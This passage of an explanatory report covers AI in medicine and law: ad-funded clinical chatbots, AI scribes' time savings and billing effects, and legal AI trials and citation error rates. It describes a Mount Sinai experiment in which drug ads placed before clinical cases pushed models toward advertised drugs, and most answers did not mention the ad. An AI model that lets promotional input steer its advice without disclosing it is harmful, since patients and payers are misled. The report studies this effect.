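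### Drug companies pay for the free answers

OpenEvidence is free to doctors because drug and medical device makers pay to advertise on it. According to iatroX's *ChatGPT for Clinicians vs OpenEvidence (2026)* (2026), a comparison by another vendor, the ads appear while an answer loads and reportedly cost $70 to $150 or more per thousand views. That is far more than ads cost on consumer social media. Doctors decide which drugs millions of patients take, and many see the ads while choosing a treatment.

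Critics see a conflict of interest in this, because the company depends on money from businesses whose products its answers compare and so has a reason not to displease them. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* asks readers how they would feel about a doctor who consults an ad-supported chatbot. Medical librarians, who normally evaluate such tools for hospitals, complain about a lack of access. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes the librarian Michelle Kraft, who could not say whether to recommend the service because she had no access to it.

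OpenEvidence argues that advertising makes its tool available to everyone. Zack, who works at the company, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that AI systems should not serve only those who can afford them. OpenEvidence also says in its press release that it has never paid a doctor to use the service, and that doctors can judge every answer by the evidence it cites. Wyse, a review site, reports that the company promises not to share users' questions, though its privacy policy lets it collect search queries and personalise ads.

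Citations only partly protect against commercial bias. An answer could recommend one drug, cite a sound trial in its favour, and leave out an equally good competitor. None of the tests above checked OpenEvidence's answers for this pattern, so the suspicion remains unproven.

Drug ads can change which treatments general AI models recommend if the ads reach the model itself. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an experiment at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. Researchers gave 12 general models 33 clinical cases, either alone or directly after a clearly labelled drug ad. The ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. In four cases, the share rose from zero to 100%. In a sample of written answers, only 29.9% mentioned the ad.

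Most of these shifts were between medically appropriate treatments, and the ads did not clearly lead the models to recommend worse drugs. Patients might therefore come to no harm, but they or their insurers could pay more for a branded product. An ad on a loading screen need not enter the model's input, but it can still influence the doctor who reads it. The researchers recommend that developers keep promotional material separate from clinical advice and test their systems with and without that material.

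## Do AI-written medical notes save time, and who pays for them?

US physicians spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026). AI scribes draft the note from a recording of the visit, and the best studies find that they save between almost nothing and about 20 minutes a day. In the US, doctors who use them also bill slightly more. Insurers pay these bills first, then pass the cost on to employers, workers and taxpayers.

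### From the conversation to the bill

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), in the American Journal of Managed Care (AJMC), describes how doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) use an AI scribe. The doctor asks the patient and anyone else in the room for consent, then starts recording on a smartphone. Soon after the recording ends, drafts of the note and instructions for the patient appear in the electronic record. The doctor reviews, edits and signs them.

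A doctor who signs an AI-written note becomes responsible for what it says. Shryock (2026) warns in *Your AI scribe is saving you time* that lawyers, auditors and patients are starting to read these notes closely.

The note also has to justify the bill. According to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, medical coders read the note and assign standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and the services provided. Many coders already use software that suggests codes, and newer tools can assign them without a person. For an ordinary office visit, one code gives the level, from 1 to 5, and higher levels pay more. Since 2021 the level has depended mainly on how difficult the medical decisions were or how long the visit took.

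Suppose a patient with diabetes comes in about a sore knee, and the doctor also adjusts her diabetes medicine. A hurried doctor may write only about the knee, and the clinic then bills a level 3 visit. An AI scribe that captures the whole conversation can produce a note that supports billing the same care at level 4.

### How much time do scribes save?

Three studies compared clinicians who had an AI scribe with others who did not. Clinicians here include doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) is another randomised trial, from the University of Wisconsin. The third study, by Rotenstein and colleagues, used difference-in-differences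 with data from five academic health systems.

| Study | Clinicians | Effect on time spent on notes |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | 238 physicians in 14 specialties | Nabla: 9.5% less per note. DAX: 1.7% less, which could be chance |
| Afshar and Baumann | 66 clinicians | 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less per day |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 1,809 with a scribe, 6,772 without | 16 minutes (10%) less per eight scheduled hours |

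The UCLA trial randomly assigned physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing product called Nabla, or no scribe for two months from November 2024. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But physicians without a scribe also became 18 seconds faster, so Nabla itself saved only about 23 seconds per note, a little over half of what a vendor would have reported by comparing its customers' times before and after.

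The trial found no clear time saving from DAX, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, since the true effect could plausibly range from 9.4% less time to 5.9% more. In *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper, Nabla users spent 7.8% less time than DAX users. That difference was barely significant, so it is too weak a basis for other hospitals to choose between the products.

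Physicians in both groups used their scribe in only about 30% of visits, which lowers the average time saved. If Nabla had no effect on the other visits, it saved a little over a minute in each visit where physicians used it.

The Wisconsin researchers ran a stepped-wedge trial, in which all the clinicians eventually got the tool but were randomly assigned to start in one of three waves over 24 weeks. Those still waiting served as the comparison group. The tool was an AI scribe called Abridge, whose vendor did not fund the trial. A typical participant used it for 71% of notes, and nearly half of the participants worked in family medicine. Both facts may help explain why they saved more time than the UCLA physicians.

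The Wisconsin trial's estimated fall in work outside clinic hours depended on a few extreme observations. The estimate was half an hour a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. When Afshar and Baumann removed the top 3%, it fell to 0.19 hours and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated saving in note time barely changed in a similar check.

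Rotenstein and colleagues had far more participants, but most chose whether to have an AI scribe. They counted everyone with access as a user, even those who never opened the software. Documentation time fell by about 7 minutes per eight scheduled hours among clinicians who got a scribe, and rose by about 7 minutes among the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and between months, they found a gap of 16 minutes. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

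Primary care clinicians saved about 27 minutes, while those in surgical specialties saved only 7. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits also saved about 27 minutes, but only 32% of users used it that often. Making everyone use a scribe more might not save them as much time, because people who find a tool helpful tend to use it more.

### Sixteen minutes per day, not per visit

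Some accounts exaggerate these results. 2 Minute Medicine's *ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes* reports the 16 minutes as the saving per visit, but a doctor with 16 half-hour visits in a day would save only about one minute per visit. Saving 16 minutes per visit would free more than four hours of that doctor's day, which is more than the 2.7 hours or so that clinicians in the study spent on documentation before they had a scribe. Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports the time saving correctly but gives the 0.49 extra visits as a daily gain instead of a weekly one.

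The saving also depends on how clinicians wrote their notes before. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of studies, covers one emergency department where notes took 28% less time with an AI scribe than with standard methods. In another, physicians spent 4.3 minutes on adult patients' notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe.

All these results are for products from 2023 to 2025. Newer models may save more time by needing less correction, and clinicians may get faster with practice. Rotenstein and colleagues had reliable estimates only for the first five months of use.

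### Why do doctors feel better if they save so little time?

Doctors feel that AI scribes save time even when their measured time changes little. The AJMC study compared UCSF doctors' opinions of their scribe with the time logged in their record system. Of 252 doctors who answered a survey, 86.5% felt that the scribe reduced their documentation time, but there was no statistically significant link between felt and measured savings. The researchers' model predicts that a doctor with no measured change had a 31% chance of reporting a significant reduction. For a doctor who saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, a very large saving, the chance was only 42.5%.

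Average documentation time in the logs fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour. There was no control group, so some of the fall may have had other causes, as it did at UCLA. Most of the savings that the researchers attributed to the scribe went to doctors who were slower at writing notes. A hospital that wants to save time should therefore offer scribes first to the doctors who spend longest on their notes, even if others are more enthusiastic.

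Burnout scores improved in both randomised trials. In the Wisconsin trial, exhaustion and detachment from work fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment did not clearly improve. At UCLA, scores on a 10-to-50 scale of burnout and working conditions improved by 2.83 points for DAX users and 2.69 points for Nabla users, relative to the control group. DAX did not clearly save time, so something else must have improved its users' scores.

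The most likely explanation is that scribes reduce mental effort. A doctor who writes notes in the evening has to remember what each patient said that morning, and one who types during the visit has to divide her attention. In *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience*, Rotenstein told TechTarget that she loves looking at her patients and listening without worrying about missing a detail. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved is unlikely to fully explain the lower burnout.

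Enthusiasm may also explain some of it. The participants had volunteered, knew whether they had a scribe, and rated their own well-being. Those without one may have felt disappointed. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) tested two products with 160 clinicians at Duke University. Burnout fell with both, but work outside scheduled hours hardly changed. Because every participant used a scribe, the trial cannot show how much burnout would have fallen without one.

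### What doctors do with the time

Doctors use little of the saved time to see more patients. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated 0.49 additional visits per clinician per week, or about one every two weeks. Average weekly visits fell during the study for clinicians with and without a scribe, but they fell less for those with one. None of the five health systems required users to take on more patients. Time saved in scattered minutes is also hard to turn into another appointment.

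Clinicians seem to use some of the time they save on documentation for other work in the record system. Their documentation time fell by 16 minutes, but their total time in the system fell by only 13.4 minutes. Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure how clinicians spent the difference, but suggest it went to tasks such as answering patients' messages or reviewing test results.

British GPs told the Nuffield Trust that they used the time AI saved them to rest and work less overtime. This doesn't give patients more appointments, but they may benefit if fewer GPs burn out and leave. In *An Evaluation of AI-Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, a study of clinicians' comments, several clinicians also said that AI scribes had not helped them see more patients. Many valued the software for producing complete notes and the wording that billing rules require.

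### Errors in the notes

The UCLA physicians said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Most were omissions or wrong pronouns. They reported one safety problem, which was mild.

Omissions from AI-written notes can be harmful. For example, if a patient mentions that she has stopped taking a blood thinner and the note leaves this out, the next doctor may assume she still takes it. The doctor who signs the note can catch the omission only by remembering the remark, but one of the main reasons to use a scribe is to avoid having to remember. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, warns that such mistakes are hard to detect and can lead to medical errors and lawsuits.

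In Wisconsin, an LLM graded 7,966 notes on a five-point scale. The notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy, 4.57 for thoroughness and 3.97 for bringing information together. These averages are high, but they can hide a few dangerous notes, and an LLM may miss the same things as the scribe. Afshar and Baumann also note that vendors can update a scribe without warning, so it may behave differently in week 15 than in week 2. They tested for such changes throughout the trial and found none.

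GAO found few independent studies of accuracy. Some products do not keep the recording or the transcript, so nobody can later check the note against what the patient said. Without such checks, the time savings are also harder to interpret, because the record system counts the minutes a doctor spends reading and correcting a draft, and a doctor who signs without reading saves the most time.

### Do doctors bill more when they use a scribe?

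Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1.2 million visits to 1,565 UCSF physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these physicians, 698 adopted an AI scribe. The researchers measured billing in relative value units. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, uses these units to price medical services and paid about $32 per unit in 2025.

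Scribe users billed 1.81 more units per week than other physicians, a rise of 5.8% according to UCSF's announcement. At Medicare's prices, those extra units are worth $3,044 per physician per year. Scribe users also saw 0.80 more patients per week, a rise of 2.8%, and billed 0.04 more units per visit.

Together these figures imply that roughly half the extra billing came from extra visits and half from higher billing per visit. Patients received care in the extra visits, so the dispute is about the increase per visit, which is about $1.30 at Medicare's prices.

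Insurers did not reject more of the scribe users' claims, which suggests the notes met their documentation rules. The bills could still be wrong, because an insurer normally sees only the claim and perhaps the note, not the visit. Most of the data also come from before the insurers' recent countermeasures.

Other estimates vary widely. Rotenstein and colleagues found $167 more revenue per clinician per month, or about $2,000 a year, which they consider conservative. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 per clinician per month, six times as much. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a vendor's account of a Virginia health system where physicians billed 11% more work units and recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that raise certain insurance payments.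 The two studies with comparison groups are better evidence of the typical effect, since vendors and hospitals are more likely to publicise large gains.

The effect could grow as hospitals look for a return on their AI scribe subscriptions. Savings on human scribes cover some of these subscriptions, but managers also want revenue. In Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?*, an industry analyst recalls a hospital executive who once called AI scribes "magic" because they brought joy back to medicine, and who now wants them to produce higher-paying codes. Dai and colleagues see a similar change among vendors, who used to stress saving doctors time in their marketing and increasingly stress revenue.

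### The rise in coding intensity at six health systems

Coding intensity is how often clinicians bill visits under codes for more complex, better-paid care. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced they were adopting AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at levels 4 and 5, the two highest, rose at all six systems, by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established patients. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80%.

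This is weak evidence that scribes caused the rise. Trilliant had no comparison group of health systems without scribes, and most of the growth in scribe use came near the end of the period. The rules for choosing a billing level also changed partway through, in 2021. Coding intensity was rising across the country too. In an earlier Trilliant analysis, the share of visits to US physician offices billed at level 4 for established patients rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. The UCSF study gives a better idea of how much scribes contributed because it compared physicians in the same health system over the same weeks.

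### Corrected under-billing or inflated billing?

Doctors may have billed too little before AI scribes. Dai and colleagues note that busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how difficult a decision was. Bobby DuPre, a medical information officer cited by Advisory Board, says that burned-out doctors often write only enough to justify a level 3 visit, even when the visit was longer or more complex. If a scribe corrects this, insurers are paying what they should have paid before.

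The alternative is upcoding, which means billing for more complex care than the patient needed or received. This can happen without deliberate fraud. A scribe might turn a passing remark about an old illness into a current diagnosis, or suggest an extra code that a tired doctor accepts without much thought.

Trilliant considers better documentation the more likely explanation. It argues that scribes follow rules, and that fraud on this scale would require a conspiracy between vendors or among physicians at unrelated health systems. Neither argument is convincing. An LLM that drafts a note can make mistakes that no billing rule prevents. Unrelated hospitals can also start coding more intensively without conspiring, because they have the same financial incentive and often buy the same products. The five systems in the JAMA study used only three products between them. In Healthcare Innovation's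 *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Trilliant's research chief, Allison Oakes, says that the company's main customers are hospitals and concedes that no hard evidence yet settles the question.

The most direct test would be an audit of recordings. Independent coders who don't know whether an AI scribe wrote the note could listen to a random sample of visits, choose the codes themselves, and compare them with the codes on the bill. This is impossible if the vendor has deleted the recordings. Dai and colleagues recommend random checks of signed notes against the audio, and Trilliant also wants audits.

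Doctors sometimes bill too much as well as too little, so a scribe that only corrected mistakes would move some visits down a billing level. A rise in billing levels with hardly any downward corrections would look more like inflated billing. Later treatment is another clue, because the conditions that scribes add to the record probably mattered if doctors go on to treat them.

The Wisconsin trial offers some support for the kinder explanation. Professional coders checked how well the billed diagnoses matched the documentation in a sample of 6,110 notes. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for other notes. But the coders compared the bill with the note, not with the conversation, so a diagnosis that the scribe had wrongly added to the note would still count as a match. The check also covered only diagnosis codes, so it does not show whether doctors chose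 the right billing level for the visit.

### How insurers respond

Insurers can downcode a claim, meaning they pay for a lower level than the doctor billed. According to Dai and colleagues, in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Aetna Better Health does similar reviews. Advisory Board, owned by the health services company Optum, puts the average difference at about $50 per visit.

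Downcoding can also reduce payment for honest bills. A doctor who spent 40 minutes on a complicated patient then either accepts the lower payment or spends time defending the claim. An insurer can instead cut its rates for everyone when contracts come up for renewal, so a small practice without a scribe loses income even though its billing hasn't changed. Large hospital systems have specialists who can adjust the software and dispute the insurer's decisions.

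Insurers sometimes gain from fuller notes. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member, which is higher for members with more recorded illnesses. An AI scribe that records another diagnosis can therefore raise the insurer's income at the taxpayer's expense. The government can later adjust its payment formula to recover some of the money.

One of the insurers' cost estimates is for AI-assisted coding software, so it shouldn't be treated as the cost of AI scribes in doctors' offices. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, estimated that AI-assisted coding had cost its members $942 million through 2025. *BCBSA* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) attributes about 70% of this to secondary diagnoses in hospital claims, such as anaemia after bowel surgery, which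 software can find in a single laboratory result. The association found no matching change in treatment. The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacked context.

LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that makers of billing tools blame the payment system rather than AI. Clinics paid by the level of each visit do have a reason to document as much as they can, with or without AI, but a tool that makes this easier can still raise costs.

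### What could this add to premiums?

DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy PwC that the cost of treating the same patient under an employer's plan will rise by 9% in 2027, the largest rise in 17 years. PwC surveyed actuaries at 27 health plans, and nearly 70% placed AI documentation and coding tools among their top three causes of rising costs. But the 9% covers all causes, and PwC ranks causes by how far they depart from past trends, not by how much money they involve. Wages, supplies and the amount of care patients use still account for more of the increase. GAO considers the overall effect of these tools on health spending uncertain.

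A rough calculation suggests that scribes alone add little to each premium. At the UCSF study's $1.30 per visit, a person who sees a doctor four times a year would cost an insurer about $5 more. If scribes raised one visit in ten by a billing level, at $50 each, the extra cost would be $20. The employer plans in PwC's survey cover more than 103 million people, so if all their doctors used scribes, the total would be roughly $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year. Employers and workers would pay most of it through premiums, except where insurers recovered the money from doctors by downcoding or cutting rates.

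## What do lawyers gain from AI once they have checked its work?

Suppose a lawyer usually takes three hours to research and write a memo on a point of law. She drafts it with a chatbot in 20 minutes, but the draft cites 10 court decisions and statutes to support its claims. If she needs eight minutes to find and read each one, checking takes 80 minutes, and her saving falls from 160 minutes to 80. In the most detailed trial, law students with AI finished most tasks in 12% to 37% less time, a much smaller gain than the speed of drafting suggests.

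### Most lawyers use AI, and many firms have no rules for it

The State Bar of Texas (2026) found that the share of Texas attorneys who use AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. Legal research was the most common use, at 53%. Among users, 63% used ChatGPT, and 30% used tools from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, including its assistant CoCounsel. Westlaw's were the most popular tools made for lawyers. Among attorneys who choose not to use AI, 59% gave ethical concerns as a reason.

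Other surveys show higher use, perhaps because they reach different lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) covers more than 700 lawyers and concludes that AI is "not an efficiency bombshell". In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of 395 law firm attorneys used AI at least weekly. Their main uses were research, correspondence, and writing and summarising documents.

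Law360 also found that among firm attorneys who use AI three or more times a week, the share who felt positive about it fell from 73% in 2025 to 51% in 2026. But this group grew from 27% to 47% of firm attorneys, and the newcomers may be less keen than those who already used it often. Frequent users who felt positive about AI rose from about 20% to 24% of all firm attorneys. Firm attorneys worry most about wrong answers.

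Many lawyers use AI at firms that have not decided how to check its work. LawNext (2026), a legal technology news site, describes a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the software vendor 8am. In autumn 2025, 69% of them used general-purpose AI tools for work, but 43% said their firm had no AI policy and no plans for one. Only 9% said their firm had a written policy and enforced it, and 54% said their firm offered no training and planned none.

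Nearly half of these respondents work alone and so have less need of a written policy, but that does not explain the whole gap. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* cites a survey by Clio, another vendor, in which 55% of small firms had no AI policy, almost the same share as among solo practitioners.

Large firms are better prepared. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that among firms with at least 500 attorneys, all 40 that gave details used AI tools made for lawyers, and most had an AI policy. On average, 78% of attorneys at firms of this size had completed AI training. Even so, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known US firms, had to apologise to a bankruptcy judge for documents full of errors.

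In the 8am survey, 61% of AI users said it saved them at least an hour a week. If those who never use AI saved nothing, that is about half of everyone surveyed, which matches the share Lazer and colleagues found across professional services. Trials that timed the work are better evidence than these self-reported estimates.

### What happens when researchers time the work?

In the first randomised trial of AI in legal analysis, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave some law students access to GPT-4. Their paper, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports large and consistent gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality.

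In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) then tested two newer kinds of tool. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Vincent AI retrieves material from a legal database to use in its answers. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 law students each completed six tasks, two with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two without AI. The researchers randomly assigned which tasks each student did with which tool. The tasks included writing an email to a client, a legal memo and a contract, and analysing a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit).

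LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the results as ranges across tasks:

| Compared with no AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time, in five of the six tasks | 12% to 28% less | 14% to 37% less |
| Quality, in tasks where it improved | 10% to 28% better | 8% to 15% better |
| Hallucinations in all submitted work | 11 | 3 |

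Quality rose in four of the six tasks, mostly those connected with lawsuits, but not when students drafted a non-disclosure agreement. Productivity rose especially sharply when they wrote persuasive letters or analysed complaints. The work improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professional tone. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, with a clear gain only when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document they had in front of them.

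Schwarcz and colleagues also report productivity gains of 50% to 130%, which look too large to use as a forecast of time saved. If productivity means quality per minute, a task done 28% better in 28% less time counts as a gain of about 78%. A few very fast students may also have raised the average. The measured times are a better basis for planning a firm's staffing.

The students' times include whatever checking they chose to do, but some hallucinations remained in their work. Students used each tool for about 254 pieces of work, and hallucinations appeared in at most 4% of those written with o1-preview and at most 1% of those written with Vincent AI. Students without AI made roughly as many such errors as those with Vincent AI. These rates are low for a student exercise, but they would soon get a lawyer who files documents every week into trouble.

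A newer trial at the University of Minnesota tested about 100 law students. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that students who used AI to combine several legal sources into one memo did 50% to 70% better than the others and finished sooner. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI.

In the last task, all the students used AI to revise a memo they had written without it. Weak memos tended to improve, while strong ones often got worse. The researchers suggest that AI sometimes replaced careful thought, and Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* adds that fatigue and time pressure may have contributed. Luck may also explain part of the pattern, because a memo that scored unusually well the first time will tend to score lower when graded again, whatever tool the student used. The task had no comparison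 group that revised without AI.

Students may gain more than experienced lawyers, who already know many of the authorities and write faster. But students may also be worse at noticing mistakes, so it is unclear which group gains more. Tests with practising lawyers are small or measure something else. In one from 2025, the only four participants saved substantial time, but the test did not measure whether their accuracy changed.

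Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared lawyers working without AI to AI tools working alone. In July 2025, ChatGPT, three legal research tools and a group of lawyers answered 200 questions about US law. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI tools scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal tools, at 80%, but scored six points lower than they did for the quality of its sources.

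This is good evidence that AI can produce a useful first answer, but it favours AI somewhat. The graders worked from lists of expected points, so the lawyers' shorter answers could lose marks for leaving out details a client might not have wanted. Vendors could also withdraw their product before publication. About one AI answer in five was inaccurate, so someone still had to check for errors.

### Checking is faster when the source is attached

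The clearest gains in both speed and accuracy come from a tool designed to make checking easy. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built it with the Superior Court of Los Angeles and describe it in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). When a company sues someone over an unpaid debt and the person does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which means winning without a contest. Court staff must first check more than a dozen requirements, including that the debt is not too old and that the company owns it. They have about four minutes per case, and the average file is 55 pages long.

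The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted such a judgment. The court should have refused 4% of them and reduced the amount in 10%. In 32%, there was another kind of error that the company should have corrected first. The AI tool suggests whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the supporting words or table in the original file. In a trial with 66 law students, those who had the tool were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate than those without it. For requirements that took a long search through the file, the tool cut errors by up to 62%.

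In an earlier experiment, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints to work on. AI highlighting of the important passages reduced the time by 30% without lowering quality, but AI summaries changed neither time nor quality. This may be because readers can judge a highlighted passage directly but have to go back to the whole document if they doubt a summary.

Legal research is harder to check, because the answer may depend on a decision the lawyer has never seen and on others the tool failed to find.

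### Why legal search fails in particular ways

The best-known failure is an invented case. American citations follow a fixed pattern: the parties' names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, and a page. An LLM can reproduce this pattern even when no such case exists, so an invented citation can look perfect. Sometimes the parts come from different cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "995 F.2d 348", cited as a case about grand jury subpoenas. The page exists, but the case on it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

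A tool can also cite a real case for something the court did not decide. Search software looks for passages that resemble the question, but a judgment may set out the losing side's argument, the ruling under appeal and a dissenting judge's opinion alongside the court's own view, all in similar words. If an LLM relies on the wrong passage, it will give a false answer with a working link.

In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking the AI tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer might say that the state's courts disagree and cite a case, but when the lawyer read the case, it did not say that.

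The third problem is law that no longer applies. When a higher court overrules a decision, the text of the old decision does not change, so it may still be the best match in the database for the lawyer's question. The overruling appears only in a later document, so lawyers use a citator, an index of how later courts have treated each decision. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should check whether an authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date, because a citation can be real without doing so.

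### How often do current models get citations wrong?

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, 2025), a Stanford test, found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, a figure that articles about legal AI often repeat. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. The test covered earlier versions of these products, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

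The newest models now rarely invent statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models about Thai law without letting them look anything up. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the sections it cited. Some small models that firms could run on their own computers did far worse, including one trained for legal work that invented 19.4%.

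Models make more mistakes with court decisions, most of which appear in few documents, than with legislation. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), which used older models, 66.9% of references to precedents were wrong, compared with 14.8% of references to legislation. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen (2026) asked 21 models to supply American case citations from memory, and the best scored below 7 out of 100. Telling the models to admit uncertainty made them invent fewer citations but did not help them find the right case.

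Newer models have also not always been more accurate. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The share of case citations that were invented or mismatched fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The newer models cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

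Real but irrelevant legal sources now seem to be a bigger problem than invented ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations by 15 models. Only 1.6% referred to a law that did not exist, but 45.2% referred to a real law that did not support the claim. The best model, GPT-5.4, was right 90.3% of the time. An LLM graded the answers, and lawyers who checked a sample agreed with it in 91% of cases.

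Legal AI tools still make errors when they retrieve sources before answering. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight combinations of search software and LLM on European data protection law and a national civil code. With the best combination, which used GPT-5, 20% of answers on data protection and 8% on the civil code contained at least one unsupported claim. The 8% figure is doubtful, because a narrower count that should include only contradicted claims, and so should be no higher, gives 16.6% for the same answers.

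Because the data protection answers were long, at about 18 claims each, one in five contained an error even though only 1.5% of the claims were unsupported. Questions with a false assumption led to especially many errors. Questions written from a legal expert's viewpoint generally led to fewer errors than those written from an ordinary citizen's, which suggests that lawyers get better answers from the same tool than their clients would.

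Commercial products did poorly in a more demanding test. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. Westlaw's survey tool was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Half of the provisions that Westlaw's tool reported did not exist, and Lexis+ AI missed 71% of real provisions.

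STARA, a research tool that tracks definitions and cross-references, scored 83%. Its score rose to 92% after the researchers found that some of its apparent errors were provisions that government attorneys had missed, even though those attorneys spend more than six months on the survey each year. The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so those scores may be slightly too low. Comparing 50 states is also much harder than answering a typical client's question.

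### How much checking is enough?

A lawyer cannot save much time by checking only a few citations, because she does not know which ones are wrong. If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being invented, and the errors are independent, a memo with 10 citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one invented citation. If the rate is 1.23%, the memo's chance is 12%. Even at a rate of 0.2%, a lawyer who files one 10-citation document a week without checking would include about one invented citation a year.

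Newer models reduce this risk more than they reduce the work of checking. Suppose the lawyer in the example spends one of her eight minutes on each authority confirming that it exists and the other seven reading it. A model that never invented an authority would then save her only 10 of the 80 minutes. She would still have to read the cases to learn whether they support her memo and whether a later court has overruled them.

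The number of authorities matters as much as the error rate. If each takes eight minutes to check, the lawyer in the example saves no time once there are 20. If one of the original 10 is useless and she needs half an hour to replace it, she saves 50 minutes instead of 80. She saves more if she already knows most of the cases, or if the document cites none, as with a routine letter. This may be one reason lawyers use AI so much for correspondence.

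Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It caught 84.4% of the errors, but judging from its overall score, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It found only about half of the wrong page references, partly because the documents it needed were not freely available. A lawyer can use such a checker to decide where to look first, but a document that passes may still contain errors.

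### Who cites invented cases in court?

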